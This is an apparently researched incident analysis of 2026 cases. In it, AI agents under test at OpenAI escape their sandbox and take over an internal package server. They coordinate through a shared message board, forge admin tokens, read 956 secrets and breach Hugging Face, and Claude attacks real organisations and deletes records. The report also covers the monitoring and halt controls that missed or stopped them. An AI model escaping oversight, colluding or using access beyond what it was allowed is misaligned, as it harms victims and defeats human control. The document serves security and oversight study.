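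Business customers have the most use for such details. Sharma argues in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* that a supplier can describe only what happened on its own systems, and that each customer must still document what happened on theirs. To search its logs for signs of a stolen credential, a customer needs to know which hours to search and what kind of credential to look for.

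OpenAI's quick notice is weak evidence that it had become more open since 2023, because its Mac apps were going to stop working and it had to give users some explanation. If the thief had taken only research notes, as in the forum break-in, OpenAI could have kept quiet.

The public learned of the Axios incident ten days after the malware ran, and of the TanStack incident within two days. Both delays could be shorter if counted from detection, but OpenAI has not given the detection dates.

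| | Axios package | TanStack package |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 31 March 2026 | Not public; no earlier than 19:20 UTC on 11 May 2026 |
| Detection | Not public; by 10 April 2026 | Not public; by 13 May 2026 |
| Who detected it | Not public | Not public |
| Containment | Not public; old macOS certificate revoked on 8 May 2026 | Not public; revocation of the old macOS certificate planned for 12 June 2026 |
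| Disclosure to authorities | Not public | Not public |
| Disclosure to the public | 10 April 2026, by OpenAI | 13 May 2026, by OpenAI |

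## OpenAI's research systems, April to July 2026: a shared credential and missed alerts

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and took control of parts of the company's research systems. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task on a computer by itself, running commands and writing files. These agents started with a credential that OpenAI had given to many research jobs, and on 26 June they used it to gain administrator rights. Staff noticed something wrong three times before an alert on 19 July led them to stop the tests. In the hours between that alert and the stop, the agents read 956 secrets.

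### One credential for many jobs

AI models under test often need to install packages. To keep test machines off the public internet, OpenAI ran an internal server that fetched packages from public registries such as npm and handed out copies. The server ran Artifactory, made by the software company JFrog. This meant that a great many test machines connected to the same server. In its technical report, released on 26 August, OpenAI said that many research jobs logged in to the server with the same credential by design.

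OpenAI intended the credential for downloading packages, but agents could also use it to leave files on the server without exploiting a software flaw. The earliest such file dates from 20 April. On 12 May an agent left a note asking others to upload a file it needed, and agents in other tests found such notes and wrote their own. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* (2026) reports that the notes grew into a message board with hundreds of thousands of posts, where agents divided up tasks and passed on credentials.

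At 20:15 UTC on 26 June, agents used a flaw in the server to turn the shared credential into an administrator's token. They created a permanent administrator account 13 minutes later and another nine minutes after that. Within days they were running their own programs on the server.

### What narrower credentials would have changed

Because the package server used a shared credential, the login did not show which test was responsible, and revoking the credential would have stopped every job from installing software. If each test had had its own credential, responders could have identified the test from the log and cut off that test alone.

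A download-only credential would also have kept agents from leaving notes in files. The notes did a lot of damage because an agent that found a flaw during one test could use them to tell agents in hundreds of other tests about it.

Separate credentials would not have removed the flaw, and an agent with a download-only credential might still have gained administrator rights. An expiry time of an hour would also have done little, because within 13 minutes the agents had an account that did not expire. Short lifetimes help more with credentials that agents post for later tests to use, since many would expire before then.

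OpenAI withdrew the shared credential when it rebuilt the server on 6 July. But the rebuilt server still answered some requests made without any credential, and on 9 July it issued agents anonymous-access tokens valid for a year. With anonymous access, it is even harder to tell from the logs who did what than with a shared account.

OpenAI had previously described stricter practices. In an older post about its research infrastructure, it wrote that access policies gave research workloads only the access they needed, and in February 2025 it said it was implementing strict access controls to protect training environments (OpenAI, 2025). The older post described policies in Kubernetes, the software that starts and manages jobs, and may have been accurate about that system. But those policies were little help when many jobs shared a login to the package server.

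### The warnings of May and June

Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet during tests that did not allow it. OpenAI does not name the team or describe any response. Sabin's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

The team may have taken it for a research finding. Models often look for ways to score well without doing a task as intended, which OpenAI calls a common problem, so a researcher who sees an agent cheat may record it and move on. A security analyst would have seen a program using the network without permission. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board at the time of the repairs on 5 and 6 July.

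On 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator rights, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a program probing machines in the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. They found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Checking the server's list of administrators would have revealed two accounts that nobody at OpenAI had created.

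The alert probably looked less serious because the agent was in a hacking test, where it was supposed to behave like a hacker. This gave the responders an innocent explanation, as Google's investigator had when Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work. The test explained attacks on its own targets, but not the use of an internal server to reach other machines.

Staff also seem to have had no rule for escalation. In August OpenAI was still working out which behaviours should trigger it, which teams had to take part and who could decide to stop a run. Without a threshold, the person on call has to justify interrupting colleagues' work, which is hard when the test may be behaving normally.

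### The outage, the repair and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the package server and took it down. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and programs the agents had installed. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC, almost nine days after the agents had gained administrator rights. By 01:16 the next morning they had a rebuilt server online. OpenAI also revoked the agents' credentials, kept the old server's storage for investigators and reported the flaw to JFrog.

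This time there was little room for dispute, since an unknown administrator account shows an intrusion whatever the test was for. But OpenAI was lucky to find it. The agents were noticed because they caused a fault, as the TanStack malware did when it broke its victim's tests. With less traffic, they might have kept their access for longer.

Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that the company cleared the message board during the repair and believed it had fixed the problem. This is hard to reconcile with leaders not knowing the board existed, unless the rebuild erased it before anyone in charge had understood it. The responders of 27 June had at least partly understood it, but their knowledge apparently did not reach the people who decided whether testing could restart.

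OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server, and later that day they set up a new message board by a different method. Revoking credentials and patching a flaw shuts out a human intruder until they find another way in, but OpenAI let these agents back in when it restarted the tests. It had also trained some of them during the weeks when the old message board was in use.

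### The stolen signing key

At 08:46 UTC on 13 July, agents copied the key that the package server used to sign its tokens. This let them make their own administrator tokens, and half an hour later they used one to list the server's users, groups and permissions. By then agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

OpenAI reports no alert about the theft of the key, which still worked after the test in which agents stole it ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found the key material in a part of the server readable without a credential and used it to forge a new administrator token. Because the key still worked, they did not need to keep an account or a hidden program that responders might find and remove.

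### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The alert that ended the tests came at 12:03 UTC on a Sunday, just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The monitoring tool had detected unusual identity-related requests involving the package server's accounts. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends, when fewer colleagues are usually available to consult, though OpenAI does not cite this as a reason for any delay.

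At 14:43 the agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's central secrets store. These included master keys for the package server and credentials for the sensors of the security monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Depending on their permissions, such credentials might let an intruder switch sensors off or feed them false readings. OpenAI does not report that the agents tried either. It does not say whether any of the secrets gave access to the storage that holds its model weights.

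The agents took full control of a machine underneath the package server at 15:59 and created another administrator account at 16:48. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert and 2 hours and 54 minutes after the agents read the secrets.

OpenAI says it stopped the tests shortly after investigating the alert, so most of the delay was presumably in opening the alert and tracing it to ExploitGym. Tracing it was probably slow because the alert pointed to a server that many jobs used, not to a particular test.

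### The clean-up

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 package repositories that had served as message boards, and shut down six groups of programs. They began rebuilding the affected machines, database and storage. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and eventually removed the package server from this research environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the company also shut down the service that ran its training jobs and brought it back with restrictions.

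By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down every job that used the family of research models mainly responsible, and it had locked away their weights. Six days later it found and shut down one more version that was still running. A company that has trouble listing everywhere a model is running will also have trouble stopping it in an emergency.

The technical report does not mention rotating the 956 secrets. OpenAI must have replaced some of them during the rebuild and probably dealt with the rest, but Grafana Labs' experience in May showed that one missed credential is enough for a thief. Stopping the agents did not remove the need for rotation, because an earlier test run had sent the package server's stolen signing key to an outside site, where someone else might have found it.

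### A rule for stopping a test

OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks while engineers strengthened the research systems, according to its 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The engineers removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, the rights an account holds even when it isn't using them. Both changes address the weakness that the agents exploited on 26 June.

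OpenAI also extended its monitoring of what its models do and, where possible, the reasoning they write down. This monitoring had not previously covered all the training and test runs in which models used tools. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which helps explain why coverage had been partial.

Under a rule in the statement, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams together if it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would have had to disprove the alert to continue the test, instead of needing a reason to stop it, and they had just confirmed that the alert was correct. The rule applies only to alerts of the highest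 priority, so much still depends on how an alert is rated.

In the technical report, OpenAI promised a severity scale for misbehaviour by models, a list of teams that must join a response, and clear authority to pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. It also planned deception-based tripwires, much like the decoy credentials that hrbrmstr set out, and a system that ends a test if nobody responds when paged. Most of this was still under development in August.

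Stopping a run may also be less disruptive than staff fear. The Next Web reports that when OpenAI moved its Astra models to more secure environments in August, their share of the company's processors fell by 59.2% within a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. The Astra work was still late, though, and that reuse was probably little consolation to the researchers who depended on it.

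### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running at the time. The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's systems came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July.

This is plausible because there was plenty to notice by then. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 50 agents posted on the new message board within hours of its creation on 8 July. OpenAI found that the models were highly explicit in their written reasoning when they tried to deceive the software that graded them. If the monitor flagged only one such agent in twenty, and its misses were independent, the chance of flagging at least one agent in fifty would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. In practice, a monitor that misses one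 agent is likely to miss others running on the same model, so the true chance would be lower.

But OpenAI was judging the monitor on an incident it already understood. The technical report gives no figure for the false alarms the monitor would have raised in the same week, and a page is much less useful if it arrives among fifty others. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists simulated attacks, audits of current activity and recorded incidents among the company's checks on its monitors. The first two are better evidence of how the monitors would handle a new kind of incident.

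Nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed the claim. Greenblatt's organisation, Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour with METR, another AI safety research group, but their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards and planned fixes. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but did not say whether this claim was among them.

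Even if the claim is right, a page on 9 July would have helped only if someone had then stopped the tests. OpenAI had received an accurate alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and had let the test continue. The 30-minute rule therefore matters more than the extra day of warning.

On 20 September an agent in training reached the internet again, which tested both the monitoring and the August rule. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Detection had improved a great deal since July, which supports OpenAI's claim, but stopping the run took five times as long as the 30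 minutes the rule allowed for a decision. OpenAI paused training for a second time, and Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) describes the company's upgrades since July as insufficient.

The times from September and the later targets can be applied to the events of 19 July, assuming that staff had stopped every ExploitGym run at once:

| Speed of the response to the 12:03 alert | Tests stop (UTC) | Compared with the reading of the secrets at 14:43 |
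|---|---|---|
| As on 19 July: 5 hours 34 minutes | 17:37 | 2 hours 54 minutes too late |
| As on 20 September: about 2 hours 30 minutes | About 14:33 | About 10 minutes in time |
| 30 minutes to decide and 35 seconds to halt | 12:34 | 2 hours 9 minutes in time |

### The changes of autumn 2026

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that is connected to every research job running a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If staff take the full half hour to decide, the halt adds only about 2% to the response time. Model output also stops if the system fails, so an agent that disabled the system would stop itself too. That is a sensible precaution after July, when agents read the credentials of a monitoring tool.

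OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, presents the halt as part of a wider set of safeguards. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. The automatic stop may save more time than the faster halt because nobody has to decide first. It is also the step that failed in September. OpenAI has its strongest models attack the new boundaries, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists new paths to the internet among their findings.

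Neither measure removes the need to control credentials. The agents read the 956 secrets inside OpenAI's own systems, so blocking internet access would not have protected them. Halting the model leaves its accounts, forged tokens and installed programs in place, and someone still has to find and remove them. The August changes to shared services and standing privileges address credential control more directly, though OpenAI has published less detail about them.

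The restart of 7 July needed a different remedy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Under a similar rule for tests, someone might have had to explain in early July what the agents had been doing on the package server and why they would not do it again.

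### The dates

The length of the intrusion depends on which event counts as the entry. The alert of 19 July came 90 days and four hours after the first file appeared on the package server, which is just longer than many companies keep their logs. The table uses stricter starting points and divides the timeline at the rebuild of 6 July, because OpenAI believed then that it had ended the intrusion.

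| All times UTC | Before the rebuild | After the rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 26 May, 18:24 (internet access); 26 June, 20:15 (administrator rights) | 8 July, 00:06 (internet access); 13 July, 08:46 (administrator rights) |
| Detection | 5 July, 19:50 | 19 July, 12:03 |
| Who detected it | OpenAI's responders, after an outage | OpenAI's security monitoring tool |
| Time to detection | 40 days from internet access; 9 days from administrator rights | 11.5 days from internet access; 6 days from administrator rights |
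| Containment | By about 01:16 on 6 July, but only until testing resumed | Tests began to stop on 19 July at 17:37; responders deleted that day's new administrator account on 20 July at 00:55 |
| Time to containment | About 5.5 hours | About 13 hours, counting to the deletion of the account |

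## Hugging Face, July 2026: an intrusion disclosed before the intruder was known

While OpenAI's agents were attacking the company's own research systems, some of them also broke into the production systems of the AI platform Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July 2026. Over the weekend they collected keys to its cloud accounts, internal network, staff chat and source code. Hugging Face shut them out on Monday and told the public on Thursday, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

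### Why Hugging Face opens strangers' files

Researchers use Hugging Face to publish models and datasets, much as programmers use GitHub to publish code. Anyone with an account can upload a dataset, and Hugging Face's servers then open the file so the website can show its first rows. The servers that do this, called workers, were part of the production environment, the systems that serve real users. They also held credentials for other Hugging Face services.

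Some dataset formats let a file point to data stored elsewhere, and others carry settings that the server evaluates while loading them. Hugging Face had a weakness in how it handled each. A specially prepared dataset could exploit the first to make a worker return private files, and the second to run commands on the worker.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the data-processing pipeline as the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". The exposure is real but less unusual than that suggests, since malware scanners also routinely open strangers' files. The usual precaution is to open such files on an isolated machine that holds nothing worth stealing.

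### From leaked tokens to source code

The agents were taking ExploitGym, the hacking test, and looking for its solutions, which they guessed Hugging Face might host. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, an agent found 14 user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face at 09:41 UTC on 10 July. It checked that the tokens allowed uploads and posted them on the agents' message board.

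Hugging Face had issued those tokens and hosted the dataset, so it was better placed than anyone to find and cancel the tokens. But they gave the agents only the rights of ordinary users, and a newly registered account would have worked almost as well for uploading a dataset.

The production credentials mattered much more. At 04:35 on 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited the first weakness, and three minutes later a worker returned its internal settings, including credentials. Within half an hour these were also on the message board, where agents in other tests could get them. That afternoon an agent used the second weakness to run commands on a worker, and the agents began to search Hugging Face's systems for more credentials. The table shows when the agents first obtained each credential or confirmed that it worked.

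| Time (UTC) | Credential | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | 14 user tokens | Uploads in the name of existing users |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Production credentials of a worker | Cloud storage and protected datasets |
| 11 July, 17:58 | Bundles of cloud credentials | Hugging Face's accounts with cloud providers |
| 11 July, 19:32 | Private key for the code repositories | Source code |
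| 11 July, 20:18 | VPN key | The internal network |
| 11 July, 21:06 | User token for the messaging platform | Staff messages |

By the following afternoon the agents also held database credentials and dozens of keys for other companies' services.

Hugging Face protected its code repositories at the network level, much like the rule that would have stopped the intruder in the invented example at the start. The agents got around this protection by using the stolen VPN key to enrol an outside machine in Hugging Face's VPN, which lets remote machines join the internal network over an encrypted connection. They downloaded the source code at 00:50 on 13 July, 29 hours after they found the key to the repositories, so the protection may have slowed them down.

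Hugging Face's own technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), lists overly broad access and long-lived credentials among the weaknesses that a capable human could also have exploited (quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*). The VPN key was almost 27 hours old when the agents used it, so a one-hour lifetime would have made that copy useless. But the agents still controlled the workers and could have gone back for a fresh key. Short lifetimes would have helped most once Hugging Face rebuilt the workers, because the stolen credentials would soon have expired without anyone having to find and cancel each one.

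SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly argues that exposed service credentials "did the heavy lifting" once the agents could run commands. The agents first got in through software flaws, then used credentials to gain most of their further access.

### How far the agents got

The agents ran commands on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level access to one cluster, a group of machines that software manages as a unit, and started a program of their own in another. According to OpenAI, they went from the first command on a single worker to this wider control in under 13 hours.

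Hugging Face recovered records of the agents' actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The early actions took place on someone else's machine, which the agents used as a base. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, a replay of the records, puts the total at 17,613 actions and shows a spike on the third day, when the agents entered production systems. Most of the actions achieved nothing. A human intruder would have tried far fewer routes and might have given up before finding one that worked.

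According to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents read was solutions to hacking challenges, stored in five datasets. The agents also read operational records of searches. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the figure of five is easy to misread because it excludes the internal systems the agents reached.

On 13 July, agents used a stolen key to change a private code repository, open a draft proposal to merge the change and trigger an automatic build, which ran a small test program. The proposal was closed without reaching any release, and Hugging Face found its published packages clean. If such a change had gone into a package that AI developers install, it could have spread much as the malicious TanStack versions did in May and become more serious than the theft.

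### Why it took a weekend

Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion. The company uses a language model to separate real warnings from the daily noise in its security records, and a combination of several warnings revealed the agents' activity.

Combining warnings reduces false alerts. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, and each of three warnings goes off by mistake on a given machine one day in a hundred. An analyst who checks every warning gets 30 false ones a day. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all three happen on a given machine on the same day is 0.01³, or one in a million, so an analyst who checks only those cases gets a false alert about once in 1,000 days. Real mistakes are rarely independent, because one faulty update can trigger all three warnings, but the reduction is still large.

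The agents' methods made individual warnings easy to dismiss. The agents began by uploading a dataset, which users do routinely. Later they sent commands to the workers and collected the results through a dataset on Hugging Face. Each worker checked for new commands every five seconds, so much of the traffic went to Hugging Face's own site.

Hugging Face has not said what time the first warning appeared. It announced on 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and Dubach dates the cut-off to Monday 13 July. The company also said it had changed its alerting so that a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that a serious signal could previously go unanswered until Monday, although the company does not say that this happened.

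A faster page would have prevented much of the damage. The agents took the VPN key almost 16 hours after entering production and the source code 44 hours after. If a responder had cut them off on Sunday afternoon, dozens of credentials would still have needed replacing, but the agents would not have obtained the code.

### When commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyze the records and find out what the intruding agents had done. Within hours, they reconstructed the sequence of events and listed the credentials involved, which would usually have taken people days. Some of the records came from the outside machine that the intruding agents had used as a base, which Hugging Face managed to copy while stopping the intrusion.

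Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face complained that the filters had held up its work while no usage policy had restricted the attacker.

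There is still a good case for the filters. A provider sees only the text a customer sends, so it can't easily tell whether someone asking a model to decode an attack program is a victim trying to understand it or a criminal trying to repair it. Both will say they are the victim. The filters may also prevent some attacks. OpenAI found that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. The agents had run without those safeguards because the test was meant to measure their full ability. OpenAI was assessing its own product after the event, but a filter that blocks Hugging Face's analysis would probably block the attack too.

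An attacker can also download GLM-5.2, so filters on commercial models reduce the number of capable attackers without eliminating them. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

A provider could instead vet security teams and give them wider access. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the intrusion, too late to help with the analysis. A company that waits for an emergency to apply will lose hours it cannot spare. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model tested and ready on a company's own machines. This would also be useful if commercial models never refused, because the records contained stolen credentials, and analysing them in-house kept those credentials from reaching another company.

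### Two credentials that matched

When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it did not yet know which model the agents ran on or whether they had affected customers' data. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and it advised all users to replace their tokens and check their accounts for recent activity. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the intrusion as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

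OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. It already had reason to suspect its own agents. The disclosure described a swarm of agents working from short-lived test machines, apparently with software made for security research. OpenAI ran tests of this kind, and eleven days earlier it had repaired a package server that its agents had taken over. But the people who handled the enquiry may not have known about the server, because the warnings inside OpenAI had not reached everyone who needed them.

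After the 19 July alert, OpenAI's responders examined an account the agents had used to store files at an outside service. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked Hugging Face to rotate them. Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them during its own incident response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this the best detail of the whole story.

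Two matching credentials are suggestive but not proof, because stolen credentials circulate and two unrelated intruders can hold the same one. Hugging Face supplied better evidence in the same exchange. Its investigators had found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package server, which an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to use.

If Hugging Face had found the server's name by 17 July, the two companies could have identified the agents by exchanging technical details that day, two days before the agents read 956 secrets at OpenAI. Neither company has said when Hugging Face found the name. A customer asking about its own data doesn't usually send a list of its servers, but after an intrusion by unknown AI agents, it would have taken Hugging Face little effort to ask every lab to check for a few addresses.

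Accounts of these days differ. According to Calcalist, Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people told Reuters that the companies did not communicate about the intrusion until around 20 July. Their account is compatible with OpenAI's if they were not counting the customer enquiry. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not reply when asked to describe them, according to extracts published by skybrian. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, citing the same report, adds that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

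### What the later disclosures added and corrected

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July, a day after the match. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" and said both had been trying to cheat in a test. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent (quoted in The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

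The statement made OpenAI's detection look better than it was by saying that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". OpenAI's August report shows that the team had noticed an attack on the company's own systems but did not connect it to Hugging Face until the next day, when Hugging Face's answer helped establish the link.

Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had yet given the dates of the intrusion. Hugging Face gave them in its technical account on 27 July, which also answered the question it had left open about customers' data. It later corrected the account's wording on duration. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the part inside Hugging Face about two and a half. The difference matters to anyone deciding which days of their own logs to search.

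Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's next update, on 28 July, had seven bullet points, while Hugging Face's account filled 23 printed pages. So Hugging Face had explained the attack in much more detail than OpenAI, whose agents carried it out. But Hugging Face had largely finished its investigation, and OpenAI was still reviewing a much longer period on its own systems.

The update corrected the phrase "pre-release model" and described the model as an internal prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release. OpenAI also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. The agents used one of the four as a relay and another for storage, and only read data in the remaining two. OpenAI said it was notifying the services directly.

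The agents needed no stolen credential to use one outside machine. Akshat Bubna, the technology chief of the cloud company Modal, said a customer had published an interface that let anyone on the internet run code without logging in. He told Axios, in *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, that Modal's own platform was not breached. This machine was the agents' base and the one they enrolled in Hugging Face's network.

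On 5 August two OpenAI employees, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, spoke at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. They traced the incident to a training run that began on 7 May, according to Fortune (2026). Before the talk, the public account had started in July. They also revealed that the agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems, and explained how the companies had discovered that they were investigating the same intruder.

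The technical report of 26 August added the timeline, the 14 tokens and the count of 41 workers. It also disclosed earlier use of Hugging Face accounts. On 13 May an agent had used an exposed user token to look for a missing file, and on 26 May agents used six more tokens to create a repository and set up relays to the rest of the internet. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this activity to the July intrusion. The report does not mention notifying the owners of these tokens or of the 14 found in July.

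Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that an independent report appeared the same day. In it, Greenblatt and two colleagues examined only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so they could not test OpenAI's account of May.

On 16 September, Reuters reported that agents had probed Hugging Face itself for vulnerabilities in May, as well as hijacking user accounts, according to researchers who reviewed the activity (CNA, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, 2026). OpenAI's August report had described the accounts and relays but not the probing. The probing is consistent with OpenAI's finding that the May activity was unconnected to the July intrusion, since different agents can look for weaknesses in the same site. But it means that Hugging Face, or OpenAI, had almost two months to notice that OpenAI's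 agents were probing the platform.

### What Anthropic found in its test records

OpenAI's statement of 21 July led Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude, its AI model, could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found that Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations, as Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

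Irregular, an outside company, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left that access open. The headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, is misleading because Claude, unlike OpenAI's agents, had not needed to break out of anything.

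Anthropic found that Claude got in by ways that included weak passwords and interfaces that required no login, and that it had not used any complex vulnerability.

In the first case, a real company had the same name as the fictional target of a test. Claude attacked the company in four runs, took credentials for its applications and infrastructure, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

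In the second, Claude published a malicious package in the public registry for Python. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One was a security company's scanner, which installed new packages to check them for malware. Claude's code stole credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. Like Hugging Face's workers, the scanner was vulnerable because it ran strangers' files while holding credentials for other systems.

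The third organisation was one of about 9,000 targets that Claude scanned after failing to reach its fictional target. Claude read credentials from a page that developers use for debugging and that should not have been public. It also used a well-known attack on the organisation's database, and stopped when it realised the system was real.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April. It was still trying to reach the third. Wiz had similar trouble getting its warnings through to AI companies. Without Anthropic's review, at least two of the victims might never have learned that they needed to replace credentials.

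That is also a strong argument for OpenAI's early statement. The statement gave little detail and overstated what OpenAI had found by itself, but a week after it appeared, organisations with no connection to OpenAI were repairing their systems because of it. If OpenAI had waited for its full report on 26 August, Anthropic would have started its search about five weeks later than it did.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth intrusion, from January 2026. It was in another set of tests with internet access, which the company discovered in August while collecting records for METR's planned independent review of the incidents. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It disclosed the fourth intrusion in September, after notifying everyone affected.

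The September account also revealed that, in the first case, Claude had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the July statement had not mentioned. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier explanation that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards concluding that they were simulated, despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic says it made the earlier claim partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. A hasty theory about a model's motives does a victim little harm, but a company needs to know at once if its records have been deleted.

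### Meta and the shared vendor

Meta also had an incident that summer. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, writes that the incidents at all three labs reportedly involved one outside testing company, Irregular. Anthropic's connection is certain because it named Irregular itself and found that all four of its cases took place in environments from the same partner.

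A shared vendor does not explain the Hugging Face intrusion, though it may have played a part in other OpenAI tests. OpenAI ran ExploitGym in its own research environment. According to its technical report, which does not mention Irregular, the route to Hugging Face went through OpenAI's own package server.

When a vendor serves several labs, one faulty setup can give all their models the same unintended internet access. Labs that share their findings can then fix it together. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's wider security changes and mentions a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August. In that case, the testers had deliberately given Claude internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions.

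Anyone on the internet could have guessed the victims' weak passwords, read the debug page or used the open interface on Modal. Better test environments would not have fixed those weaknesses, and Anthropic's review can show only what Claude did on those systems.

### The dates

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion into its production systems about two and a half days after its credentials first leaked. That is well below the 9-day median that Mandiant found for companies that detect an intruder themselves. An OpenAI agent is first known to have used a Hugging Face user's token 59 days before that leak.

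| | Hugging Face | Organisations entered by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 13 May 2026 (a user's account); 11 July, 04:38 UTC (production systems) | January 2026 for the earliest; April for the earliest of the three disclosed in July |
| Detection | By 13 July; exact time not public | 24 July for three; August for the fourth |
| Who detected it | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring | Anthropic, in its test records |
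| Containment | 13 July | Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July |
| Disclosure to authorities | By 16 July | Not mentioned in Anthropic's July statement |
| Disclosure to those affected | Public advice to all users on 16 July | From 27 July; all notified by September |
| Disclosure to the public | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI, which named its models | 30 July for three; September for the fourth |

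## OpenAI and Anthropic, autumn 2026: outside researchers get into internal systems

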